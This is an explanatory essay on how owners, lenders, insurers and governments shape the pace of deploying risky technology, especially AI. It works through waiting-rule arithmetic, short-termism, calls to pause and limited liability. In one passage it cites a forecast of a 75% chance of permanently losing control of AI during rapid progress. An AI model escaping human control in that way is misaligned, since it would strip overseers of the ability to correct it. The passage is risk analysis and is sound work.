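# How Those Who Control Capital Affect the Speed at Which Risky Technology Is Deployed

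## Who controls the resources, and what it means for a call to pause to be heeded

How fast a risky technology comes into use depends partly on who owns, funds, supplies and buys it. Economists, historians and lawyers have studied this in industries as different as nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. In the last few years the question has become pressing in artificial intelligence, where companies need enormous sums to build their systems and some of their own executives say development is going too fast.

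A *resource holder* is a person or organization whose control of money, shares, credit, key inputs or large contracts lets it change what a developer can do. *Deployment* means using a technology outside the laboratory, including within the developer's own business. For example, an AI company that uses a new model to write its software has deployed that model, even if no customer can buy it. A *call to pause* is a public or internal demand to delay, slow or stop a technology until people better understand or control its risks.

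Those who control capital often want risky technology deployed quickly, but a lender who is worried about being repaid can also stop a project. In some cases, a change of owner may make no difference to the speed of deployment.

### The resource holders

Founders control many large technology companies through dual-class shares, in which some shares carry more votes than others, so a founder can sell most of a company and still run it. Mark Zuckerberg has around 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the economic interest, according to Railpen's *Pre-declaration* (2026), in which the British pension investor announced how it would vote at Meta's annual meeting. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, goes further in separating votes from economic interest. Under the arrangements in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, its seven co-founders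 jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits, while a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects most of the board.

Before a company goes public, venture funds often supply much of its money. They pay it out in rounds, commonly take a seat on the board, and usually have to return cash to their own investors within a decade or so. Public shareholders frequently get less say. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a vote. Public shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise new money or pay its staff in shares.

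Lenders have no votes either, and can influence a company only through the loan agreement or by refusing to lend. Large customers and suppliers of key inputs exert influence through contracts, and one firm may have several of these roles. Amazon and Google own Anthropic shares that carry almost no votes, but they also rent it computing power, so they have much more influence than their votes give them.

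Governments pay for research, buy products, license them, and can cut off the supply of an input by restricting its export. Philanthropic funders support early work that no investor would fund, and groups that campaign for or against a pause.

Insurers, the remaining group, seem at first well placed to slow deployment. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy against errors by AI models that pays out at most $50 million, while specialist insurers put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation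 and Adoption*, thinks this lack of coverage does slow AI down and wants policy to make insurance speed it up instead.

Yet the lack of insurance has not stopped the largest developers from growing. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic telling investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The share sale still raised $81 billion. An insurer's refusal probably slows a hospital or bank that wants to use AI more than it slows a developer with access to that much cash.

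### Five levers

Resource holders can change a developer's pace in five ways.

- Giving or refusing money. In April 2026 Google committed $10 billion to Anthropic immediately and up to $30 billion more if it met certain milestones, as Nolan (2026) reported.
- Voting and appointing directors. Elon Musk held about 85% of the votes in the rocket company SpaceX when it filed to list, enough to elect every director, according to Fortune (2026).
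- Contract terms. The software company Oracle gave notice that delays at a New Mexico data centre were beyond its control, which protects it if the site opens late; Reuters' *Analysis-Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say* describes how the notice unsettled other lenders.
- Control of inputs. SpaceX sells Anthropic computing power for $1.25 billion a month and also owns xAI, a rival developer, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) sets out.
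- Political spending. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

Each of the five can speed up or slow down release. For example, Google's milestones would push Anthropic towards early release if they were tied to sales, and towards later release if they were tied to passing a safety test.

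The data-centre contracts are easier to interpret, and they seem to reward haste. Blue Owl, the investment firm behind the New Mexico site, has about $3 billion of its own money in the project and earns a lower return until the building is finished. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* describes a hedge fund that declined to invest in another project after it found that the company under contract could leave the deal if the project ran more than three months late. The fund's caution slowed construction, or at least did not help it, but the fund feared delay. A financier can therefore hold up one project and still want every project it does finance to finish as soon as possible.

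### Whose interests come first

Shareholder primacy is the view that managers should put shareholders first. Milton Friedman gave the best-known statement of it in a 1970 essay for the *New York Times*. He argued that an executive is the owners' employee, owes them profit within the law and without fraud, and spends their money whenever he gives up profit for a social cause. Owners who care about the cause can pay for it themselves. On this view, an executive should heed a call to pause only if pausing is profitable or the law requires it. The main reply, stakeholder theory, is that a company must also consider the workers, customers and neighbours its decisions affect. This reply has more force for dangerous technologies than for corporate charity, because a shareholder can give her dividends to a museum but cannot use them to undo a disaster. Some companies have written part of the reply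 into their charters. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose, and it warns investors that this may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. Both views concern what managers should do, and evidence is needed to establish what they actually do.

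### Measuring pace

A researcher who claims that owners changed the pace of a technology has to measure that pace. The four usual ways of measuring it can each mislead.

The time from discovery to sale is a useful measure for drugs and chemicals, because patents and approvals record the dates. It works less well for software such as language models, which rarely have a clear date of discovery. A long gap may also mean only that nobody wanted the product. The length of testing is closer to what most people mean by caution, though a short, well-designed test can find more than a long, poor one. The release date is public and easy to check against an earlier promise, but it doesn't show when the company began using the technology internally. The share of the budget spent on safety is a measure of effort, but a company can spend a large share on safety and still move very fast. That share also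 depends on how spending is classified. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could count the engineers' salaries as either safety or commercial spending.

Even a short delay can be significant if a company is progressing quickly or has only a small lead over its rivals. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a large AI model, in which it learns from a very large body of data.) He called the delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates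 AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If that is right, a six-week delay gives up roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

But it delays the start of training. Anthropic could still release the model on the original date by shortening the later stages, and a researcher who looked only at release dates would then record no pause.

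### Four outcomes of a call to pause

Developers can ignore a call to pause. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, but no leading laboratory did so.

Those who control the resources can adopt a pause for a short time. Anthropic's six-week delay is an example so far, although Amodei said he would extend it if safety work had not gone well enough by January.

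Companies can agree to slow down on the condition that their rivals do too. Much of the plan that Amodei published in September 2026 depends on others joining in. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plan calls for the leading AI companies to coordinate with the help of democratic governments, and for an attempt to bring in authoritarian governments. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to the part that gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, without waiting for a general agreement. Conditional promises to carry out the rest may never take effect if every company waits for the others.

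A government can also make a pause binding, and in November Amodei asked for that too. He wanted the US government to have the power to halt work on a model too powerful to contain easily, and he wanted Congress to bar developers from using their latest models to train later ones for 60 to 90 days. *‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, describes both proposals, which would not be binding until Congress passed them.

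To count a call to pause as heeded, one needs some reason to think that work would have gone faster without it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development over nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026, but an endorsement does not by itself stop any work. Work can also be delayed for unrelated reasons. The New Mexico data centre that is to serve OpenAI is running about a year late, far longer than Anthropic's six weeks, because the developers had trouble securing electricity, and no warning about AI caused the delay.

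### The missing comparison

The same difficulty affects every claim about owners. Suppose venture funds back ten technologies and university grants support ten others. The first group reaches the market in four years on average and the second in seven. That difference alone doesn't show that the funds' money saved three years.

It may have saved none. Funds look for technologies that seem close to working, and those might have taken four years under any owner. Write *F* for the time the funded technologies took, *U* for the time the unfunded ones took, and *F\** for the time the funded ones would have taken without the funds. The gap in the data splits into two parts:

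*U* − *F* = (*F\** − *F*) + (*U* − *F\**)

The first part is the effect of the money, and the second is the difference between the technologies themselves. If *F\** is four years, the money had no effect. If it is six, the money saved two years, and the choice of technologies accounts for the remaining year of the three-year gap. If the funds chose hard problems that would otherwise have taken nine years, the money saved five, and the raw gap understates its effect. Nobody observes *F\**, so a correlation between money and speed proves little, however large the sample.

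Lichtenberg reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with several share classes did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks, while companies with a single class did 2.4 points worse. Founders with secure control may make better decisions, or founders of the most sought-after companies may be able to insist on keeping control because investors will accept almost any terms to get in. We can't tell which from the returns alone.

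A rough version of the missing comparison is sometimes available. After Meta's shareholders voted on proposals in May 2026, a newsletter writer recalculated the totals in *Meta AGM Results* without Zuckerberg's shares, assuming he had voted all of them against every shareholder proposal.

| Shareholder proposal at Meta, 2026 | Votes in favour | In favour without Zuckerberg's shares |
|---|---|---|
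| End the dual-class structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Hold an annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Oversight of the use of data for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

By this calculation, Zuckerberg's control decided the first two votes but not the two about AI, which the other shareholders would have rejected anyway. This is evidence against the idea that outside owners want to impose caution and only the founder stops them. The evidence is limited, though, because investors who won't accept founder control may never have bought Meta shares, and those who kept their shares might vote differently if their votes could win.

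Researchers have four main ways to get closer to the missing comparison, including surveys and natural experiments. In a survey, they ask managers what they would do under other conditions, such as whether they would delay a project to meet a profit forecast. This addresses the right question, but managers don't have to act on their answers and may find it convenient to blame investors. In a natural experiment, researchers compare similar groups that an outside event, such as a court ruling, affected differently. This gives the best evidence of cause if the groups were alike beforehand, but the results apply to the companies and rules studied and may not carry over to a technology with much larger dangers.

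Unlike a table of averages, a historical case can show who refused what, when, and for what stated reason. But it can't show how often such refusals happen, and historians tend to write about the dramatic ones.

An event study compares how a share price moved after some news with how it would have been expected to move without it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, but this does not establish that investors like caution. The shares were also recovering from a fall the week before, and Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption. The company had listed only eleven days earlier, so there was almost no trading history for estimating a normal day's movement. Even without these problems, an event study would measure only how investors expected the delay to affect Anthropic's value, not whether any of them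 had pressed for it.

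## Theory: how time horizons change the best date to deploy

Even an owner who cares only about money can gain by delaying a dangerous product, because disasters are expensive. How long the owner should wait depends on how fast tests reduce the danger and on the owner's *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which they mark down future gains and losses. At 10%, $110 next year is worth $100 today.

### The waiting rule

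Consider a company with no rivals that would pay for all the harm it caused. Its product would earn *V* but has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that costs *L*. Releasing the product now is worth

*V* − *pL*

The company could instead spend a year on tests that lower the probability of disaster by *d*. It would then earn its money a year later, so with a discount rate of *r*, waiting is worth

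(*V* − (*p* − *d*)*L*) / (1 + *r*)

If releasing now would be profitable, waiting is better when

*dL* > *r*(*V* − *pL*)

The left side is the expected loss that the tests prevent. The right side is a year's interest on the value of releasing now.

Suppose the product would earn $10 billion, a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a year of tests would cut the chance of disaster from 3% to 1%. Releasing now is worth $7 billion. Releasing in a year is worth $9 billion at that date, or $8.2 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. By the rule, the tests prevent $2 billion of expected loss and cost $0.7 billion in interest, so the company should wait. It should still wait at 20%, but above about 29%, which is $2 billion divided by $7 billion, it should release now.

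The discount rate also affects how long the company should go on testing. After the first year, the remaining risk is 1%. If a second year of tests would lower it by another half a percentage point, it would save $0.5 billion and cost $0.9 billion in interest at 10%, so the company should stop testing and release. At 5%, it should test for the second year too. A much smaller reduction in risk can justify a short delay. At 10%, a six-week delay costs this company about $77 million in interest, so it should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.08 percentage points.

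These figures are for a disaster that happens at release. Some harms, such as cancer caused by a chemical, take much longer to appear. If the $100 billion loss came ten years after release, its present value at a 10% discount rate would be only $38.6 billion. The tests would then prevent $0.77 billion of expected loss but cost $0.88 billion in interest, so a company with an ordinary discount rate would release at once.

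### Pressure from the share price

Large companies can usually raise money for far less than 29% a year, so a company like the one in the example ought to wait. But its managers may act as if the rate were much higher. *Short-termism* means choosing a smaller early gain over a larger later one because of pressure or bias, rather than because the early gain is worth more.

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows how the stock market can cause short-termism even if investors are rational and managers never succeed in fooling them. In the paper's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part, which is luck. Nobody can observe the two separately, so investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. If earnings are $1 higher than expected, investors raise their forecast for every future year by some fraction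 of a dollar, *α*. At a discount rate of *r*, an extra *α* dollars a year forever is worth *α*/*r* today, so the company's market value rises by that amount.

The manager can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's. She might cut customer service or pass up a profitable investment. The first dollar she gains this way costs the company 1 + *r* dollars next year. Each further dollar costs more, because she gives up the least profitable projects first. The model depends on outsiders being unable to see her do this.

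She cares about today's share price because she will sell a fraction *π* of her shares at that price and keep the rest. Selling makes her less concerned about next year's loss, and it gives her a direct gain from a higher price. She therefore keeps borrowing from next year until the last dollar costs the company

*c′* = [(1 + *r*) / (1 − *π*)] × [1 + *πα*/*r*]

The manager's hurdle rate, the lowest return at which she will make an investment, is *c′* − 1. If she sells no shares, it equals the true discount rate. If the discount rate is 10%, she sells 8% of her shares, and *α* is 0.1, her hurdle rate is 29%, which is just high enough to make her immediately release the product in the earlier example.

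Investors understand the manager's incentives and subtract the amount by which they expect her to inflate earnings, so the share price is right on average. But if she stopped inflating earnings, investors would still subtract that amount and conclude that the company was doing badly, which would leave her worse off. Shareholders would gain if she could commit to investing properly, but she can't. Stein compares her position to a prisoner's dilemma.

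The fraction *π* can also stand for the chance of a takeover, the need to sell new shares, or pay that depends on the share price. A company with plenty of cash is under less pressure than one that must keep raising money from investors. The most expensive technologies would therefore be especially vulnerable to this pressure, since few developers can fund them from their own earnings.

However, Stein's argument applies more directly to the quality of testing, which outsiders find hard to judge, than to the launch date, which is public. A company that skips three months of tests and launches early may look to investors like one whose engineers finished ahead of schedule.

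The finance economist Michael Jensen, by contrast, thought that managers became short-sighted when they owned too little stock or misunderstood what determined its price, and that pressure from shareholders mostly stopped managers wasting money. A manager who asks for patience may only want less oversight. Stein accepts that shareholder pressure can eliminate bad projects, but he argues that it also eliminates some good ones, because investors don't know everything a manager knows.

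Jensen cited evidence that share prices usually rise when companies announce new investments, and concluded that managers had no reason to cut investment to please the market. Stein replies that prices would also rise if managers were investing too little. If they approve only projects that return at least 29%, every project they announce is very good news. Similarly, if share prices rise when companies announce safety delays, the reason may be that managers choose only delays with an obvious benefit. The rise would not show whether they had rejected other worthwhile delays.

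Jensen also pointed out that young companies such as the biotechnology firm Genentech could make losses, invest heavily, and still have high share prices. This fits Stein's model, because investors can learn little about the future of a company without a finished product from its current earnings. If *α* falls to zero in the example, the manager's hurdle rate falls from 29% to about 20%, and she waits. But investors may judge a young company by something else, such as its number of users or how often it releases new products. Its managers would then have the same reason to inflate those figures.

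A financially strong company may also have less need to impress investors. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) presents a related model in which managers know whether a fall in their company's value is temporary, but investors don't. Managers facing a temporary fall cut investment to raise earnings and show that the company is sound, but companies with strong fundamentals don't need to send this signal. By the same reasoning, the strongest developer in an industry might find it easiest to announce a delay.

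### Tenure, funds, elections and present bias

Managers can also be impatient because they may leave before they benefit from waiting. Suppose the manager in the example gets a share of the product's value, but only if she still has her job at the release. At a discount rate of 10%, a 15% chance of losing her job during the year of tests is enough to make her prefer immediate release. Share vesting, the gradual transfer of promised shares to employees, can have a similar effect. A manager who receives and sells a large block of shares this year cares more about this year's price. If she had to hold the shares for five years after leaving, she would have a reason to care about what happened after the launch.

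A venture fund's deadline for returning its investors' cash need not make it impatient, because a fund with one year left could sell its stake to a more patient buyer. If the buyer could see that the tests were worthwhile, the price would reflect the $8.2 billion value of waiting. The deadline matters when buyers can't judge the tests, because a stake in a product that already has customers is then much easier to sell.

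A fund may also demand a projected return of 30% a year because many of the companies it backs will fail. This makes sense if the projections assume success. If they already allow for failure, using a 30% discount rate counts the risk twice and greatly overstates the cost of delay.

Elections also give politicians a deadline, which can either hasten or delay deployment. A minister who funds a new technology may want the jobs and the opening ceremony before the vote, and voters are unlikely to reward her for avoiding a disaster. But a visible failure just before polling day would lose votes, so she may prefer to put off a risky launch until after the election.

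People also tend to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately, which economists call *present bias*. A simple model multiplies the value of everything in the future by a fixed fraction, such as 0.8, on top of the usual yearly discount. The $8.2 billion value of waiting is then worth only $6.5 billion to the biased manager, so she takes the $7 billion now. A year earlier, both options would have been in the future, so the 0.8 would have applied to both and she would have chosen to wait. She can therefore sincerely promise a year of tests and then break the promise when the product is ready.

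Present bias can hurry a launch when the benefit comes first, but it can also cause too much delay when the risk comes first. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to swim but hesitates to get into cold water. Similarly, if launching a technology means facing a frightening risk today for a benefit later, people may postpone it each time the date arrives and never launch it.

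### When waiting brings information

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the tests make the product no safer, because the company may learn that it should cancel the release. The *option value of waiting* is the gain from delaying an irreversible choice while learning more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, set out the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a wild area. They showed that people who plan around average outcomes and ignore what they will learn later choose the irreversible action too often, even if they don't mind risk.

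Suppose there is a 3% chance that the product's design is dangerous, and a dangerous design would certainly cause the $100 billion disaster. A year of tests would catch two out of three dangerous designs, and the company would abandon any design that failed. It would then release the product 98% of the time, with a 1% chance of disaster overall. Waiting would be worth $8.8 billion next year, or $8 billion today at a 10% discount rate, while releasing now is worth $7 billion. A manager who forgot that she could cancel the release would value waiting at only $6.4 billion and would release immediately. The $1.6 billion difference between the two estimates of waiting is the option value.

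This value disappears if the company can withdraw the product later at no cost, or if only real use can reveal the danger. In practice, people learn about a technology both by using it and by letting time pass. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how to regulate a company when both kinds of learning matter. In the model, the company chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back. The technology is either good or bad for society. The company takes more risk than society would like, because it gets an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm. The regulator doesn't know the company's exact preferences and may not see everything the company learns.

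The proposed solution is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the technology's scale that changes as the regulator learns more. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. Below the cap, the company chooses its own scale and pays no tax.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy guarantees society a better worst-case result than the cap. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the best the regulator can do is choose the path itself, and the cap achieves this. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. Since it is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that makes it hold back would make society want it to hold back too. They also prove that, for a technology with a finite number of possible scales, the cap is the only policy with this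 guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to revise halfway through. A regulator that announced a tax, for example, might later find that a different tax would work better.

The proof assumes that the company and the regulator share a discount rate, so it doesn't directly cover a company that hurries because its managers are impatient. A cap also doesn't help when a company is more cautious than society would like.

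Koh and Sanguanmoo think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training was premature, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. People do learn less about a technology when nobody is developing it, which is a real drawback of pausing. The lack of significant harm is weaker evidence, because a company that skips its tests may have made a bad decision even if no accident follows.

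So far the benefit of the tests, *d*, has been a known quantity. In AI it is the main unknown, according to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He values a month's pause in development as

*mA* − *w*

where *A* is the total risk of catastrophe still to come, *m* is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the risk from keeping existing AI systems running for that month. If safety research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and pausing only adds risk.

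Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group describes an 18-month period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it can outperform top human experts at nearly every mental task. It estimates a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI during this period if development proceeds at full speed. In Gan's calculation, a pause is most valuable at the start and becomes harmful after about 16 months, when existing systems are already dangerous and there is little future risk to reduce. However, he chose the value of *m* so that a year's pause would match the group's guess that strict regulation could lower the risk to 40%. His result therefore shows what the group's guesses imply and is not independent evidence that pausing works.

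Gan also asks whether a government could promise to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling, about 1.6% for each of three companies, while delaying AI by no more than a year. To stay below the ceiling, researchers would have to halve the danger of the final system 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. The one-year limit on delay leaves 30 months in total. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

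One policy that would work at 69% of the assumed productivity is to do only safety research for a year, then develop AI at the original speed and use all spare computing power for safety. The risk of catastrophe would be 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but all of it over the first two. An investor who had to sell within two years would therefore regard the policy as a total loss, while one who could hold for five would see a modest loss.

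### The case for speed

Delay also hurts the people who would have benefited from the technology. The *V* in the waiting rule is what the company earns, but customers often gain much more than they pay. Suppose the product in the example were worth $30 billion to society. At a discount rate of 10%, a year's delay would cost society $2.7 billion and prevent only $2 billion of expected loss, so society would be better off with immediate release even though the company would prefer to wait. At 3%, which is closer to the rates governments often use, society would also be better off waiting.

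Bostrom makes the strongest version of this case for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such an AI could cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. In his simplest calculation, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it now raises life expectancy if

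(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

A risk of 96% would still be a terrible one to take if a short delay could reduce it, so Bostrom also works out the best launch date. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate today (1 in 40), *m₁* the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), *p₀* the risk of launching now, and *s* the continuous yearly rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best delay in years is

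*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *s*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows some delays calculated from it.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If safety work is very slow, waiting brings little benefit, and people die in the meantime. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The best delay is longest when safety work moves at an intermediate speed.

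In this model, impatience leads to a later launch. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate raises the best delay from 8 months to about 2.6 years. The company in the waiting rule earned its money as soon as it released the product, so discounting made it hurry. Here the main benefit is centuries of extra life in the distant future, while a failed launch kills people now, so discounting shrinks the benefit much more than the danger. Bostrom finds that the effect reverses if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because the benefit then starts immediately. A high discount rate therefore favours whichever choice brings benefits sooner and losses later, which isn't always the faster launch.

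Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Those who control capital tend to be older and richer than average, so their age would favor an earlier launch and their wealth a later one.

His practical advice is to develop the technology quickly and then, once researchers can study the actual system, pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Gan finds some support for pausing later. If safety research became three times as productive during the 18-month period, and half of what researchers learned at the start became useless by the end, the best time to begin a year's pause would be after about nine months. But pausing then instead of at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

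Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. For instance, work might move to less careful developers, or pausing too early might make people less willing to accept a pause later.

The argument leaves out everyone who might live in the future, whose interests could outweigh those of people alive now. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that judging the best date overall would require other important considerations. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that readers would take the paper as support for acceleration even though it assumed away most moral and practical problems. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he did not endorse this way of judging the question, but thought it worth studying as one part of a fuller view.

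In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for acceleration, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he reaches 65. Someone alive today can therefore oppose speed for selfish reasons if they think the risk is high and that waiting would reduce it.

### Error or preference

In the waiting rule's example, the company can have $7 billion now or $9 billion in a year, a 29% return for waiting. An owner who needs cash sooner can borrow at 10%, or sell shares to someone who can wait, and still let the company delay. If owners can do this easily, their impatience is no reason to release early. A company that bears all the losses and still releases early is probably making a mistake, or its managers are pursuing interests that differ from the owners'.

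A present-biased manager makes an error by her own standards, since a year earlier she would have chosen to wait. The manager in Stein's model makes no error, because inflating earnings is her best response to what investors expect, but the shareholders still lose. In both cases a binding commitment would help, such as a rule, set before the product is ready, that fixes how long testing must last. Those involved should want such a rule if someone offers it early enough.

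Someone with a true preference for speed would refuse it. People can't borrow years of life as they can borrow money, so a dying patient who wants an experimental drug now may not be making a mistake. The same can be true of an ageing investor who hopes that AI will cure the diseases of old age. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent from advanced AI, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more. Showing such an investor a better calculation of his own interests would not slow him down. The objection to his choice is that other people would bear most of the risk.

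## Theory: what changes when owners are shielded from the losses

The waiting rule assumed that the company would pay for all the harm it caused. But a company with $10 billion can't pay for a $100 billion disaster, and its owners rarely have to make up the difference. The other $90 billion is an *externality*, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

If the owners of the same product can lose no more than their $10 billion stake, a year of tests still cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1%, but saves them only 2% of $10 billion, or $0.2 billion. Releasing now is worth $9.7 billion to them, so at a 10% discount rate the delay costs them $0.97 billion in interest. They release immediately, and would do so at any discount rate above about 2%, whereas owners who faced the whole loss would wait at any rate below 29%.

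In this example, the cap on owners' losses matters far more than their impatience. Few investors have a discount rate below 2%, so even very patient owners would release immediately. Releasing now instead of waiting gains them $0.7 billion but raises the expected loss to everyone else by $1.9 billion. A much higher cap would have the same effect, since at a discount rate of 10% owners release immediately if they stand to lose less than about $43 billion.

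A cap can also lead owners to launch a product that nobody should launch. If the chance of disaster were 15% and no test could lower it, the product would be worth minus $5 billion once all the harm was counted, but its owners would value it at $8.5 billion.

### Where the cap comes from

*Limited liability* is the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, whatever harm the company does. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, point out that the rule moves risk to other people without removing it. They argue that if General Motors shareholders had to pay the company's unpaid debts, each would need to keep track of what it owed and how rich the other shareholders were. It may well be cheaper for lenders to accept the risk in return for higher interest, but accident victims haven't agreed to such a bargain.

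Even without limited liability, nobody can pay more than they have. Lawyers call a party that can't pay the full damages *judgment-proof*. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm and treats that harm as a possible loss of only $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million of assets could likewise lose only that amount if its nuclear plant did billions of dollars of damage. The company may therefore build a plant that shouldn't be built, and may also spend too little on safety. In Shavell's model, a party with very few assets takes no care, and care increases as assets grow.

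The problem is less severe under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required, so taking proper care removes the liability. Suppose a court would accept the year of tests as proper care. At a 10% discount rate, owners would then wait if they had more than about $30 billion at stake, compared with $43 billion under strict liability. Owners with $10 billion at stake would still not wait. The lower threshold also depends on the court knowing how much testing is enough, which is doubtful for a new technology.

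Debt gives owners a further reason to gamble. Jensen and Meckling observe that nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in $10,000, because the owner would keep most of the gains if an unlikely bet succeeded, and the lenders would bear most of the losses if it failed.

Suppose a company owes $80 million and can build one of two versions of a product. The cautious version will be worth $100 million for certain. The risky one is equally likely to be worth $160 million or $40 million, so it is also worth $100 million on average. The shareholders get $20 million from the cautious version. From the risky version they get $80 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $40 million. The extra $20 million comes from the lenders. The shareholders would prefer the risky version even if its good outcome were only $130 million, which would make it worth less on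 average than the cautious one.

Economists call this *risk-shifting*. Lenders who expect it will lend less for the same promised repayment, so the owners bear the cost. That gives the owners a reason to accept loan terms that forbid the risky version, and debt can therefore slow a company down. But these terms are meant to protect repayment, and people who live near the company's factory have no such agreement to protect them. If the company fails, lenders with a claim on its assets usually collect before accident victims do.

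Making lenders pay the victims might not do much to prevent disasters either. Lenders would recover the cost by charging more interest, which they would collect only if no disaster happened. The borrower would then have less to gain from avoiding one.

### Whether AI developers could pay

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether the leading AI developers could pay damages of $20 billion. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund the paper. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, but that many of the start-ups probably could not in mid-2025. He thought Anthropic might survive by raising more money from its investors. Since Anthropic's share sale, a $20 billion claim would threaten it much less.

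Trout was surprised to conclude that a lack of assets is not the main reason AI developers take too little care. He puts more weight on the race for customers, safety research that rivals can copy, and overconfident founders. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if the law made OpenAI and xAI hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times.

The $20 billion test can't show that he is right about those two men, though he may be. Trout chose the figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and he deliberately took no position on how much harm AI might do. The owners in the example would still release immediately if they had $20 billion at stake, because the disaster would cost $100 billion. Even a very rich company is partly judgment-proof if its liabilities are as large as some insurers fear.

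### Insurance as a brake

Insurance can undo the effect of the cap. Suppose the law requires the owners to insure the $90 billion they could not pay themselves, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the loss it expects. The premium is $2.7 billion if they release now and $0.9 billion if they test for a year first. Releasing now is then worth $7 billion to the owners and waiting $8.2 billion, the same as if they had to pay for the whole disaster, so they wait.

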